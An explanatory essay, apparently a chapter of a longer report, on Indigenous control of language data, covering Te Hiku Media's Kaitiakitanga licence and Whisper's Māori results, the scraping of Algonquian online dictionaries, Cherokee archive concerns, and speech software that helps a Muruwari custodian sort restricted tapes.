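Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* turns this idea into terms of use, with a separate version for each service. In the preamble shared by all versions, Te Hiku Media argues against open release because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from tools and data that are open to everyone. It says that by simply opening their own tools and data, Māori would "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

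The version for Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, has the most detailed terms on recordings. The app scores a user's speech on the phone and sends nothing to Te Hiku unless the user chooses to share it. If the user shares a recording, Te Hiku becomes the kaitiaki of it and of the information attached to it, including the model's scores and the user's progress. Te Hiku may use these to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. Every use must fit Māori values and help revive the language.

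Rongo users therefore explicitly agree to model training, but no speaker in the UCLA archive or reader in the New Testament recordings is known to have done so.

Te Hiku Media keeps guardianship of the transcription service Kaituhi and of the Papa Reo API, through which other software can use its models. ITU reports that partners may not use the data in applications that put people under surveillance, discriminate against them or violate human rights.

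The licence requires contributors to place a lot of trust in Te Hiku. It is a "living license", and the Kaituhi version evolves "as we see fit". The Rongo terms contain no procedure for taking back a recording and name no outside body to judge whether a use fits Māori values. A Creative Commons licence has the opposite weakness, because the licensor cannot revoke it. The contributors' main protection is that the five iwi own the guardian and can hold its trustees to account. This is a strong safeguard for someone from Kaitaia but a weaker one for a volunteer from the South Island who read phrases for the 2018 campaign.

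Te Hiku also keeps the copyright in the licence text, and others need permission to use it. A New Zealand government lab got permission and made the licence its default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab planned to write the licence into each image, report or video so that the conditions would stay with any copies. This would be harder for speech data, since such notices tend to get lost in training.

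### 1,381 hours labelled Māori

OpenAI, by contrast, trained Whisper on audio that already had a transcript on the internet, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper does not name the websites the audio came from.

OpenAI's software cut the audio into 30-second pieces, each paired with its text. One program predicted the spoken language and another predicted the language of the text. If the predictions matched, the piece became training data for transcription. If they differed, the piece became training data for translation into English when the text was in English, and was discarded otherwise. For example, a Māori news item with Māori captions would count as transcription data, and the same item with English subtitles would count as translation data.

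Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio include 117,000 hours of transcription data in languages other than English and 125,000 hours of translation data. The rest is English speech with English text. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, a 2023 report from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's Context, lists 1,381 hours of Māori, about 0.2% of the total, but does not specify whether they are transcription or translation data.

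The 1,381 hours of Māori are very probably translation data. The 117,000 hours of transcription data cover 96 languages, an average of about 1,200 each, so 1,381 hours would have made Māori one of the better-supplied languages. Radford and colleagues found that a language's hours of transcription data predict its error rate well. On recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences, Whisper made fewer errors in more than fifty other languages, including Icelandic, Welsh and Kazakh, than in Māori, which would be surprising if it had been trained on a large supply of transcribed Māori.

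If so, some of the hours may not be Māori at all. Any English recording that the program mistook for Māori would have had English captions, and so would have gone into the Māori translation data. This happened with Welsh, which Whisper translated badly despite having some 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data, more than it had for French or Spanish. Radford and colleagues inspected the Welsh data and found that most of it was English speech. They published no such count for Māori. If the mistake was as common there as in Welsh, fewer than 700 of the hours are Māori. But the program may also have filed some Māori speech under other languages.

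The table shows the results for different sizes of Whisper. The translation score, BLEU, rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one.

| Whisper model | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, Māori | BLEU score, Māori to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 12.4% | 94.5% | 0.3 |
| Base | 8.9% | 77.5% | 1.0 |
| Small | 6.1% | 59.5% | 3.9 |
| Medium | 4.4% | 77.8% | 8.5 |
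| Large | 4.5% | 45.7% | 9.4 |
| Large-v2 | 4.2% | 38.5% | 10.2 |

The best Whisper model made nearly four errors for every ten Māori words, about nine times its rate in English. The medium model did much worse than the small one, which suggests that Whisper was unreliable in Māori. In translation, the best model scored 10.2 for Māori, compared with 13.0 for Welsh and 32.2 for French.

Te Hiku's 10% error rate and Whisper's 38.5% come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Whisper had not trained on any of the recordings in its test, while Te Hiku's test sentences probably resemble its training data. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same recordings, preferably ones that neither developer had chosen.

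### The critique and an experiment

Te Hiku's research project, Papa Reo, published a response to Whisper, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, a few months after the model's release. In it, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) wrote that they were struck by how little attention Whisper got when image generators were being widely criticised for using artists' work. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted their central questions about where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and "who gave them the right to create a derived work".

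Mahelona and colleagues also put these questions to the makers of FLEURS, the recordings of Wikipedia sentences read aloud that were used to test Whisper. Radford and colleagues answer the first question only in general terms, by pointing to the web. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

The uncertainty about the 1,381 hours only partly weakens the critique. If half of them are English, OpenAI took less Māori speech than its critics believed, but it would also have released a Māori model without knowing how much Māori was in the training data. It could have found out by having one speaker of the language listen to a sample.

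Te Hiku's team fine-tuned Whisper on Māori and New Zealand English, and the error rates fell significantly, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a short summary of the team's post. The team decided not to deploy such a model because of the ethical problems and the potential harm to Indigenous languages.

The Hugging Face model page *Whisper Small Maori* describes a version of Whisper's small model fine-tuned on the Māori part of FLEURS in only 500 training steps. Its word error rate was 30.5%, compared with 59.5% for the original small model and 38.5% for the largest, though the scoring may have differed slightly. The page's sections on intended uses, limitations and training data contain only a note that more information is needed. Because OpenAI released Whisper openly, anyone can make a Māori recogniser like this one, with or without Māori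 involvement.

Te Hiku's refusal was consistent, because if it had built its service on Whisper, it would have benefited from the collecting it objected to and could hardly have asked others not to. But it lost little by refusing, because it had thousands of hours of its own recordings. The invented Coyote community in Liu and colleagues' paper, with six hours of usable recordings, would lose much more by turning down a free model already trained on a great deal of speech. For a community like that, how a company gathered its data is one consideration among several.

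The user mmitchell posted a public request, *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It asked Whisper's developers to work with Māori to establish how others may use their data, then retrain all the Whisper models without Māori-language data and release them again. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version.

Retraining Whisper without the Māori data would mean repeating the training on the other 99.8% of the data, and it would not affect existing copies. It would also rely on the same labels that wrongly marked English speech as Welsh, so it would remove English speech labelled as Māori and keep any Māori speech labelled as another language. OpenAI could more easily have asked permission before it released Whisper, or held the Māori data back until someone had checked it.

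### Who is selling Māori?

Te Hiku has objected to a company that asked for Māori recordings, as well as to OpenAI, which did not ask. Shortly after the first version of the Kōrero Māori app, an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for recordings of their voices to develop real-time translation. ITU reports that Te Hiku regarded this as "indigenous data theft". Each speaker who took part would presumably have agreed to it, so the objection rests on the community's authority over the recordings.

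Not all Māori accepted this. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, discusses the company, apparently Lionbridge, in a blog post from around 2018. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru argues that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their own language. The examples include an online Māori dictionary that charges its users, and people who invented Māori terms for Android phones and Samsung printers without sharing them. According to Taiuru, nobody objects to such things until they threaten a Māori business.

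Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but thinks the organisation had a conflict of interest, because it was competing with Lionbridge for the right to digitise the language. Māori is an official language, the government spends tens of millions of dollars a year promoting it, and campaigners have fought to get it into every school. Taiuru concludes that the language does not belong to one person, one iwi or even Māori as a whole, and that nobody can colonise it. Interpreters and native speakers stand to lose most from automatic translation.

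However, the post opens by describing all voice recognition of Māori as colonisation, whoever builds it, which is hard to reconcile with its ending. It also retells a story in which the hero Māui needs his aunt Hine-Roriki to call up a wind. When she refuses, he traps her voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind himself, and will not give the voice back. Taiuru takes this as a warning that once someone has recorded a voice, its owner can never recover it.

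The conflict-of-interest charge has some merit, because Te Hiku decides who may use its data and also builds products that compete with those of the companies it turns away. But its products pay for work on the language in a poor region, while a company's profits would go elsewhere. The better test is whether Te Hiku treats other Māori organisations fairly, and Taiuru's examples are not about that.

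Taiuru later moved closer to Te Hiku's position. In 2023 Context quoted Taiuru as warning that peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised in this information society". Taiuru has also proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's, arguing that existing licences rely on European ideas of property and ignore Māori ones.

### A voice from under eight hours of speech

Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student there, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of the central North Island. The fullest account is a May 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, which Telkom University reposted. Keegan recruited one speaker, the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa, who knew what the recordings were for and was paid.

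Katipa first read passages from books, which gave four and a half hours of speech. Keegan's brother Peter, a specialist in Māori linguistics, then supplied a list of sentences and words, including very rare ones, to fill the gaps. After cleaning, the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, under a quarter of the length of an average New Testament recording.

Spelling was one difficulty, because some Māori words differ only in the length of their vowels. *Keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* means to creak. Eng used a set of rules to convert the text into symbols for sounds, so that the model did not have to learn those rules itself from plain letters. Eng chose Piper from three open-source systems. It can run on a local computer without an internet connection.

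The team reports a word error rate of 6.78%. If this is a recogniser's score on the synthetic speech, as in Meta's test of its voices, it depends partly on how good the recogniser is. The listening test is more informative. The team played real and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the listeners were members of Katipa's family.

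Te Hiku was the project's external partner and Google gave money, according to the University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice*. Keegan says the grant came with no conditions and no ownership stake. Keegan objects to companies that scrape Māori text and speech, own the output and leave Māori with no say. That objection does not apply to a gift to a project that Māori control.

Keegan explains that the voice belongs to Katipa under intellectual property law, but in Māori terms it belongs to a collective, because Katipa received it from ancestors and has to protect it for the next generations. So the university has not released the model. Keegan is discussing with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, how they can become its guardians. The company Catalyst IT donated a year of hosting and computing.

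For one known voice this arrangement works well. Katipa can object, the iwi can object, and there are no copies elsewhere.

Keegan wants other iwi to follow, and hopes there will eventually be separate language models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and others. 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025) also reports that the technology could include other dialects. Recordings of one good speaker are enough to make a synthetic voice, but recognisers and language models need much more data. Te Hiku restored its northern dialect partly with recordings from around the country, which an iwi that trained only on its own speech would not have.

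### Working with Google, or without it

In July 2026 the Māori Language Commission, the government body that promotes the language, announced a collaboration with Google. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* that Google Maps users in New Zealand will soon hear Māori place names pronounced more accurately.

This addresses one of Te Hiku's complaints. Peter-Lucas Jones, its chief executive, told Scoop in 2024 that global companies' pronunciation of Māori was unacceptably poor, and that the bigger problem was that no proficient speakers took part in making the tools. In NIRS's *Maori-led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive*, Jones distinguishes natural change in a language from "white assimilation", by which English has altered Māori pronunciation. Hearing place names mispronounced on millions of journeys would add to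 that effect.

The Commission's choice doesn't resolve the complaint about ownership. Google Maps remains Google's product, and Jones has said that Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks their language. But the choice is easy to defend, because drivers will use Google Maps whatever the Commission does, and a place name on a road sign is public in a way that an elder's interview is not. Giving Google an archive of recordings would be harder to defend.

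Other Māori technologists want to keep more Māori data under Māori control. In February 2026 Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that Māori language and knowledge were "too important to hand over" (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI*, 2026). In November Amber Craig ran a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit that compared the taking of data with the surveying and taking of Māori land. She argued that overseas companies will profit from Māori data and then sell it back to Māori as knowledge about their own ancestry (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). At Papawai Marae, in the Wairarapa region, Craig and others are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on that land.

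Craig's proposal goes further than Te Hiku's licence, because it would bring back data that others already hold. It would work for files on a government or university server, whose holder can hand them over and delete its copies, but not for data already absorbed into Whisper's weights.

A third group wants influence over AI more generally. *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reports on a partnership from August that aims to put tikanga (Māori custom) at the centre of AI. The partnership's leaders take it as given that AI will spread and ask whether Māori will help shape it.

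### What Te Hiku offers now, and to whom

Te Hiku now offers Kaituhi for transcription, the Papa Reo API for developers and Rongo for learners. About 20 Māori radio stations use Whare Kōrero, and each controls its own material. People can use Te Hiku's recogniser through its services, but they cannot freely download it as they can Whisper. The *IEEE Spectrum* article's description of the recogniser as released under the Kaitiakitanga licence may therefore give the wrong impression. Te Hiku does not openly release the Māori data either, and it decides on requests for data or tools according to Māori custom.

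Te Hiku Media writes in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) that its team is too small to answer every request, and that it gives priority to Indigenous communities and to people committed to helping them revive their languages. Kōrero Māori has also collected Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori, and Lee reports that Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people in Canada have begun similar speech recognition projects. Jones told Context that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

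Much of this work has depended on public money. The government's science fund agreed to pay for Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, so that grant is due to end in 2026 or 2027. After that, Te Hiku will still need staff who can tell when a new version of its recogniser no longer picks up the northern *wh*.

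## Three attempts to use the Algonquian dictionaries

Te Hiku can turn companies away and still build a speech recogniser, because it has its own engineers, servers and recordings. Most communities that put their language online have far less. In Canada, speakers of about a dozen Algonquian languages share one system of online dictionaries, which the linguist Marie-Odile Junker runs with a small team at Carleton University in Ottawa. In 2023 three outside groups tried to get material from it. One asked and accepted a refusal, and the other two copied what they wanted.

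### Twelve dictionaries on one system

People speak Algonquian languages from the Atlantic coast to the Rocky Mountains. Passamaquoddy, the language on the Fewkes cylinders, is one of them, though its dictionary is a separate project. The Carleton project grew out of an East Cree website that began in 2000 with the Cree School Board in Quebec. It now supports twelve dictionaries, including ones for Innu, Atikamekw and Blackfoot. The Innu dictionary has more than 27,000 words with French and English translations, according to the Innu Language Project. Another dictionary covers Proto-Algonquian, the ancestor language that linguists have reconstructed from its descendants. The project also offers verb guides, lessons, oral stories and an atlas of recorded phrases, with 25,108 sound files from 68 speakers in 58 communities. Visitors search for more than a million words a year.

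Linguists and speakers compiled the dictionaries together. For East Cree, the *Web Dictionary Credits* list ten people whose voices are on the site and more than two dozen elders and others who helped. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council has paid for much of the work since 2000, with support from the Cree School Board, according to *Projects Summaries*. The council's grant for the shared system was $500,000 for 2014 to 2023, according to the First Nations University of Canada's page *Algonquian Atlas and Dictionaries Project*. That is little more than $50,000 a year for a dozen languages. The servers come from a national research computing service. In *Indigenous language technologies and online resources* (2020), Junker and Delasie Torkornoo, who was the project's technical director, complained that they had to renew their access every year and feared losing their data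 if they didn't.

Access depends on the language and the user's level. A public visitor can look up words and send comments to the editors. An assistant may be able to attach a sound file to an entry without changing anything else, while senior editors can do more. Junker and Torkornoo (2017) explain in *Algonquian Dictionaries Project* that the administrator keeps a list of what each user may create, read, change or delete. These levels protect the database from mistakes and from edits by outsiders, but they don't protect anything the public can read.

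Ownership also varies. The Cree School Board holds the copyright in the East Cree dictionary. On the Blackfoot Language Resources site, each item belongs to its contributor, not to the editors. So nobody, including Junker, can give permission for the whole collection.

### A team that took the example sentences

Junker published an account of the three attempts in 2024. In the most serious, a computer scientist whom Junker calls "professor X" wanted to build machine translation for an Algonquian language, "language Y". The professor had tried several times to recruit organisations and Indigenous scholars who worked on the language, but they answered that they were not interested in AI and machine translation at the moment.

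In March 2023 a couple of the professor's students wrote to the dictionary's editors and administrators, asking for the data as spreadsheets and for full access to the databases. They learned that they needed the language group's permission, but the team went ahead without it and extracted all the dictionary's example sentences, each in three languages.

Developers of machine translation need translated example sentences most, as the Kalamang experiments showed. The public could not get the Algonquian sentences as a set, and Junker does not explain how the team got them. Presumably a program opened the entries one after another and collected the sentence on each page, which the server would handle as a long series of ordinary visits.

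In October 2023 the team presented a paper on its experiments at a conference. The paper cited the dictionary as its source and described the work as a collaboration with the language group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous co-editors was at the conference and noticed. The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors then signed a joint letter asking the team to delete the sentences from every repository, corpus and backup, stop using the word "collaboration", and respect the OCAP principles.

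Junker does not report whether the team complied. As Junker describes it, the letter did not mention the models the team had trained, which would still work after the sentences were removed. Junker raises retraction, compensation and legal action only as questions a group in this position might consider.

The students clearly lacked permission. The people with authority had already declined to take part, and the editors had told the students whom to ask. The claim of collaboration may have done as much harm as the copying, because readers of the paper would have taken it to mean that the community had agreed. The claim might well have gone unchallenged if the co-editor had not attended the conference.

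### Linguists who asked and were refused

Between July and October 2023, linguists at a European university made a more careful request. They were using AI to study how word forms change over time. Most of their data came from Indo-European languages, and to correct this bias they wanted the Algonquian verb guides, which list a verb's many forms, and the Proto-Algonquian dictionary.

The linguists asked whether the project had the data in a spreadsheet and, if not, whether their own data specialist could scrape the site. They also asked whether they could include the material in their own archive, possibly an open one, if they cited the source. After several messages and a video call, they drafted an agreement, which the project helped to edit. Junker considered it quite restrictive and respectful of OCAP. The linguists submitted it to the Indigenous group, which refused because of what the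 professor's team had done. The linguists accepted this and left the Algonquian languages out of their research.

The group's caution makes sense. It had little to gain because the linguists' grant included no money for the data, and it had just seen how little a researcher's respect for permission could mean. An open archive would also have put the verb forms beyond anyone's control, although Junker does not say whether the final agreement still allowed one. But the refusal affected the team that had asked properly, not the professor. It also worked only because the linguists respected it, since they could have copied the verb guides from public pages.

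It is less clear whose permission the Proto-Algonquian dictionary needed. No community speaks the reconstructed language, and the evidence for it comes from many languages whose speakers might respond differently to a request for permission. Junker does not describe a separate decision about this dictionary.

### A faulty copy, sold to its owner

The third event did not involve AI. Between 2010 and 2013, an Indigenous institution worked with the project to build an online database of oral stories, with audio, video and text in three languages. In early 2023 a web design company offered to improve the site's appearance. The person who signed the contract judged the site by its looks and did not know about the carefully organised database behind it.

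The company scraped the stories from the public pages and rebuilt the database with many mistakes. The project stores its data separately from the pages that display them, so a program that copies the pages gets the words and sounds but can easily lose the links between them. The company put the result on a commercial server, and nobody knows the exact terms. It charged a large sum, and Junker thinks a tenth of that would have paid for a proper update.

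The institution had the authority to hire the company and agreed to a redesign, but it did not knowingly agree to scraping. Asking two questions from Junker's list for such contracts would have prevented the scraping: how the company plans to retrieve the data, and whether the owner can supply the data in proper form. Junker reports no refund, repair or complaint.

### One side of the story

Junker wrote the account alone, after discussions with Indigenous partners who wished to stay anonymous. It does not name the professor, the company, the language or the conference either, so an outsider cannot check whether the team later corrected its paper or ask what the professor meant by "collaboration", which might have referred to a speaker who had agreed to help. The account also omits the European linguists' view of the refusal.

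The central facts are still believable. The professor's team cited the dictionary in its paper, and a co-editor was there when it presented the work. Junker also treats the European linguists generously, so the account is not simply a complaint about outsiders. It covers only events the project says it can solidly prove, and Junker thinks there were probably others.

After Meta released its synthetic voices, Junker thought it likely that developers had copied the project's sound files to make voices of their own, or would do so. This suspicion has less support than Junker's others. Meta's voices came from New Testament readings, and Junker offers no evidence that anyone has used the project's recordings to make synthetic voices.

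### The cost to ordinary users

Junker writes that scraping forced the project to halt some of its work on search, application programming interfaces (APIs), open-source practices and free open access. An API would let a phone app or spelling checker look up an Innu word without keeping its own copy of the dictionary, but a scraper could use it to collect the same clean entries. In 2017 Junker and Torkornoo had described APIs as the way for the dictionaries to expand and share what they could do, and had already linked the dictionaries to WordNet, a database of English synonyms.

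The project also put a notice on the credits pages of its dictionaries and verb guides: "Data-mining and scraping strictly prohibited." The first version included the words "without permission", but the team dropped them after realising that it had no time to handle requests and consult every group concerned. A team like the European linguists would now read the notice and leave without asking, but the notice would hardly stop a team like the professor's, which had ignored a direct answer.

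The Blackfoot site has a better notice. It also forbids scraping, but it begins by allowing visitors to freely use the material to teach and learn the language and culture. Any other use requires the original contributor's permission.

People can still look up words for free, so their loss is mostly the improvements that the team would otherwise have made. Such losses are hard to measure, and nobody has tried. They also affect a project whose team does not oppose speech technology. Torkornoo first developed ReadAlong Studio, which matches text to speech in audiobooks, for books in Atikamekw, East Cree and Innu. The National Research Council of Canada then helped to automate it, according to its *Project to update the Algonquian dictionaries, linguistic atlas, and other learning tools*.

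Open tools can also cause problems without any scraping. In late 2023 a social service in Quebec's prison system asked Junker to put a short Cree text into Roman letters, because not all prisoners could read syllabics, the script in which many Cree people write. The text was actually French. Somebody had typed it into the project's converter, which changes letters into syllabics, and had mistaken the result for a translation. Junker points out that if a bot collected such text from the service's social media page, a developer would train a model on text labelled as Cree that no Cree speaker could understand. Whisper's training data similarly included English speech labelled as Welsh.

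Pine and the two organisations behind the 2026 guide, to which Junker and Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona contributed, describe a "smash-and-grab" approach to data that ignores terms of use. They advise communities to publish terms, install protection against scraping, and consider closing some or all of their language data to the public. Closing a dictionary is a drastic step, because a Cree speaker's grandchild in a distant city may have no other way to look up a word. Requiring a login would deter casual learners more than a determined company. The museums and libraries that GLAM-E Lab surveyed were reluctant to require logins for similar reasons.

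### The same offer to three communities

Liu and colleagues imagine a more open approach in a thought experiment about three invented communities. A company that makes a popular language-learning app offers to work with each community in exchange for its language data, which would either be made public or become the company's property.

Elephant, whose language has about ten million native speakers and official support, accepts. Ocelot, whose language has about 500,000 speakers and a hundred hours of recordings that a trusted professor collected, says she will think about it. Coyote refuses. A professor once recorded dozens of hours with her elders, then stopped giving the recordings back, and no other copies exist. A few generations earlier, the government had tried to destroy her language.

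The three answers are sensible given what each community would lose. Elephant gathered and transcribed its sixty hours in less than a year and could do so again. Coyote's recordings took five years and come from elders who will not be there to repeat them, so Coyote would be giving away much of the material anyone will ever have. Like Coyote, the Algonquian group that turned down the European linguists refused a newcomer because of what an earlier researcher had done. The story is invented, so it is not evidence of how often communities refuse or why.

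Liu and colleagues also surveyed 23 language teachers from four endangered-language communities in North America. Nineteen thought speech recognition could be useful. One opponent called it a way for linguists to fund their own projects, producing texts that would "sit on the shelf of some archive". The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that many teachers would welcome such tools and that the terms matter more than the technology.

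Liu and colleagues recommend that fluent elders receive physical copies of all recordings and keep at least a shared copyright, which their descendants inherit. They add that a speech recogniser should not require a community to hand its data to outsiders. The request for complete files and full database access would conflict with this principle even if the students had accepted the refusal.

Their own project was on Cayuga, an Iroquoian language that about fifty elders speak as their first language. One of the two researchers already knew the community and introduced the other. They proposed software that divides long words into their meaningful parts, starting with words from a published grammar, and asked whether that would help. Community members replied that teachers already split verbs this way, sometimes in colours, and that it helped students. The researchers started work after hearing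 this, whereas the professor's team had never established that speakers wanted what it was building. They had prepared 262 words by the time they wrote the paper. A translation system needs far more data, so the example does not show that a community would agree to one.

### A Cherokee archive with open pages

The Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence (DAILP) has a problem much like Junker's. Ellen Cushman, a Cherokee Nation citizen and professor at Northeastern University in Boston, leads it. The archive publishes Cherokee letters, funeral notices, stories and government documents with translations, and other tribes can use its software for free to set up their own archives.

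Cherokee community members choose the documents. The staff check them for private or culturally sensitive content and return anything doubtful to the community members, who alone decide whether to publish it, according to DAILP's *Culturally Sensitive Information*. The archive can also display Traditional Knowledge Labels like those on the Passamaquoddy cylinders, but community members have decided that the current collections contain no traditional knowledge.

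This is more community control than most archives offer, but nearly all of it comes before publication. It keeps a sacred text or a family secret off the web. It does much less to stop a company from training a model on ordinary Cherokee sentences, such as those in a funeral notice that is harmless for people to read. In *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), Cushman writes that extracting data for large language models affects every digital archive and open-source project. She connects the recent scraping bots with an older habit of taking from communities in the name of documentation.

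Many Cherokee people are wary of such models. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports on a survey of 91 people at the Kituwah Celebration in June, including elders, speakers and learners. Opponents of generative AI in Cherokee teaching outnumbered supporters by four to one. The most common written concern was the environmental impact of data centres. Respondents also repeatedly asked who owns the language, and some worried that companies would train future models on whatever people typed in. The survey covered only people at one event who chose to answer. It was a project of the Eastern Band in North Carolina, which has a separate government from Cushman's Cherokee Nation.

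One respondent suggested that the tribe train its own small model and run it on tribal servers. The model would need a lot of Cherokee text, so the community would still have to decide which letters and stories to train it on, including some that people had agreed to publish only for others to read.

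## Muruwari recordings: speech tools under a custodian's control

A community can also use speech software without training a model of its own language. Roy Barker, a Muruwari elder in Australia, is the custodian of tapes that his grandfather Jimmie recorded, and he decides who may hear them. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (San, Bartelds and colleagues, 2022), which Barker co-authored, describes software that transcribes only the English on the tapes, so that the custodian can sort them by reading the transcripts.

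### Jimmie Barker's tape dictionary

Muruwari is a language from the country between the Culgoa and Paroo rivers, on the border of New South Wales and Queensland. San and colleagues call Jimmie Barker (1900–1972) its last first-language speaker. As a young man on the Aboriginal mission station at Brewarrina, he recorded Muruwari and Ngemba elders singing on an Edison phonograph. He got a tape recorder in the 1960s and set out to make a "tape dictionary" of Muruwari, according to the ANU School of History's *Truth-telling Muruwari Way*.

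Jimmie Barker usually worked alone, giving a Muruwari word or phrase, then discussing it in English. On one tape he explains how to describe the Southern Cross as it rises, stands at its highest point and sinks, and later how people made nets to trap emus, according to *Sound recordings collected by Jimmie Barker, 1971* (2022), a guide from the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS). Unlike the speakers in the UCLA archive, he chose what to record and knew he was making a dictionary.

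He did not control how the recordings were catalogued. Janet Mathews, who started the project, got the institute to fund the recorder and tapes, and the institute filed some of the recordings under her name. A later project worked to restore the family's name and rights. San and colleagues count 136 hours of recordings, and the School of History gives 113.

Roy Barker listens to the tapes and decides which parts anyone may hear, which are for Muruwari people and which are for his family only. Nobody else can start transcribing a tape until he has done this. By 2022 he had spent four years reviewing about 40 hours of tape, and at that rate the other 96 would take nearly a decade.

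The institute's guide to the 1971 tapes lists them as "open for listening", which seems to conflict with San and colleagues' statement that access depends on the custodian's permission. One possible explanation is that software needs a copy of a tape, and the rules were stricter for copying than for listening. For two tapes from 1968, AIATSIS let Indigenous clients make copies with Roy Barker's permission, while others also needed Susan Upton's permission. Another possible explanation is that the guide covers only 22 hours of recordings, all of which the custodian may already have reviewed.

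### Reading the English to sort the tapes

The software works in three steps. First, a program finds the stretches of speech. This removes most of each tape, because Jimmie Barker often paused to think. In six recordings totalling almost six hours, the researchers found 81 minutes of English and 22 minutes of Muruwari.

Second, another program labels each stretch as English or Muruwari. The team started with a free model that can identify 107 languages, but it labelled 15% of Jimmie Barker's English clips as Welsh and only 10% as English. The researchers kept the part of the model that turns a clip into a list of numbers describing its sound, and replaced the part that chooses the language. Their replacement multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

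P(English) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The program learns the weights from clips that a person has already labelled, and it needs no specialised processor.

Third, a speech recogniser transcribes the English clips and leaves the Muruwari ones blank, producing a rough text with time codes. The custodian can scan this text to make a first decision on each recording. People with lower levels of access can then listen to the recordings he has cleared and correct the text.

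Until then, no outsider has to hear the tape, and the software doesn't transcribe the songs, names or stories told in Muruwari. If the software mistakes a Muruwari clip for English, it will probably write nonsense that reveals little. The English transcript can still be sensitive. One of the six recordings moves from honey and beeswax to a massacre at Hospital Creek, which Jimmie Barker had heard about from his mother and other older people. The transcript of such a tape needs the same access conditions as the tape.

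A rough transcript is more useful for finding recordings that need restricting than for confirming that a recording is safe. Even with a third of the words wrong, the custodian would probably notice the account of the massacre, but a restricted name spoken in Muruwari without any comment would appear only as a blank. He could check for such names by playing only the Muruwari stretches. If the remaining 96 hours are like the six recordings, they contain about six hours of Muruwari.

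New projects can keep sensitive material out from the start. The project behind *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* excludes taboo material because Google will use the data and the team expects to open the corpus to others. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts, and speakers record themselves at home. Jimmie Barker's tapes have no such limits on content, and his accounts of violence and mission life are part of their value.

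### Ten clips and 39 seconds

Three annotators labelled the six recordings, all of which Roy Barker had cleared, and the researchers then tested how few of the labels they needed. Ten clips of each language were nearly enough to train a program to tell the two languages apart. It scored 0.87 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.93 when it learned from all 3,892 training clips. With five clips of each language, scores averaged 0.84 but varied much more with the choice of clips. The training and test clips all came from the same man, so recordings with several speakers would probably need more training clips.

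For English, the team used a model from Meta researchers that had been pre-trained on audiobooks, volunteers' recordings and telephone calls. Its word error rate (WER) on Jimmie Barker's speech was 36.3%, and it misrecognised regional words such as "kangaroo". Fine-tuning on 65 minutes of his speech lowered the WER to 10.1%, and fine-tuning on only 39 seconds lowered it to 19.1%. The researchers repeated the 39-second experiment with ten other samples, and the WER was between 16.7% and 19.5% each time.

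Their earlier experiments had needed 39 minutes of training data to get a similar result. In those experiments, the team had given the model a new list of letters in a different order, so an output that used to mean E might now mean C. The model had to relearn which output stood for which letter, and after 13 minutes of training data it still got 98% of words wrong. San and colleagues therefore estimated that the model needs at most 39 minutes of data, and possibly only 39 seconds.

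They also tried adding a small language model to predict which words are likely to follow each other. They trained it on 8,359 English sentences from a dictionary of Warlpiri, another Aboriginal language, after asking the dictionary's maintainers. The language model helped in the earlier experiments but made the 39-second version slightly worse.

### Four annotators and three recordings

To measure the time saved, four annotators worked on three more recordings, each about half an hour long. They either did a task from scratch or corrected the software's attempt.

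| Task for a half-hour recording | From scratch | Correcting the software |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the stretches of speech and their language | 85.5 minutes | 82.5 minutes |
| Transcribing the English | 91.5 minutes | 59.3 minutes |
| Total | 177 minutes | 141.8 minutes |

The total fell by 20%, almost entirely because of the transcription. Correcting the boundaries took about as long as marking them by hand. The software often split an English sentence at its pauses, which look much like the pauses between an English phrase and a Muruwari word.

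The figure is a rough estimate. Two people who corrected the same draft of the same recording took 55 and 71 minutes, a difference nearly half as large as the whole saving. The annotators also knew Jimmie Barker's voice well, having spent almost 40 hours between them on his English. Fine-tuning made little difference to their speed. They needed 63 minutes with the original model's drafts, and 55.5 and 59.5 minutes with drafts from two fine-tuned versions. An archive with a similar collection in English and one other language could therefore probably skip fine-tuning the recogniser. Across all 136 hours of recordings, using the drafts would save about 160 hours of work.

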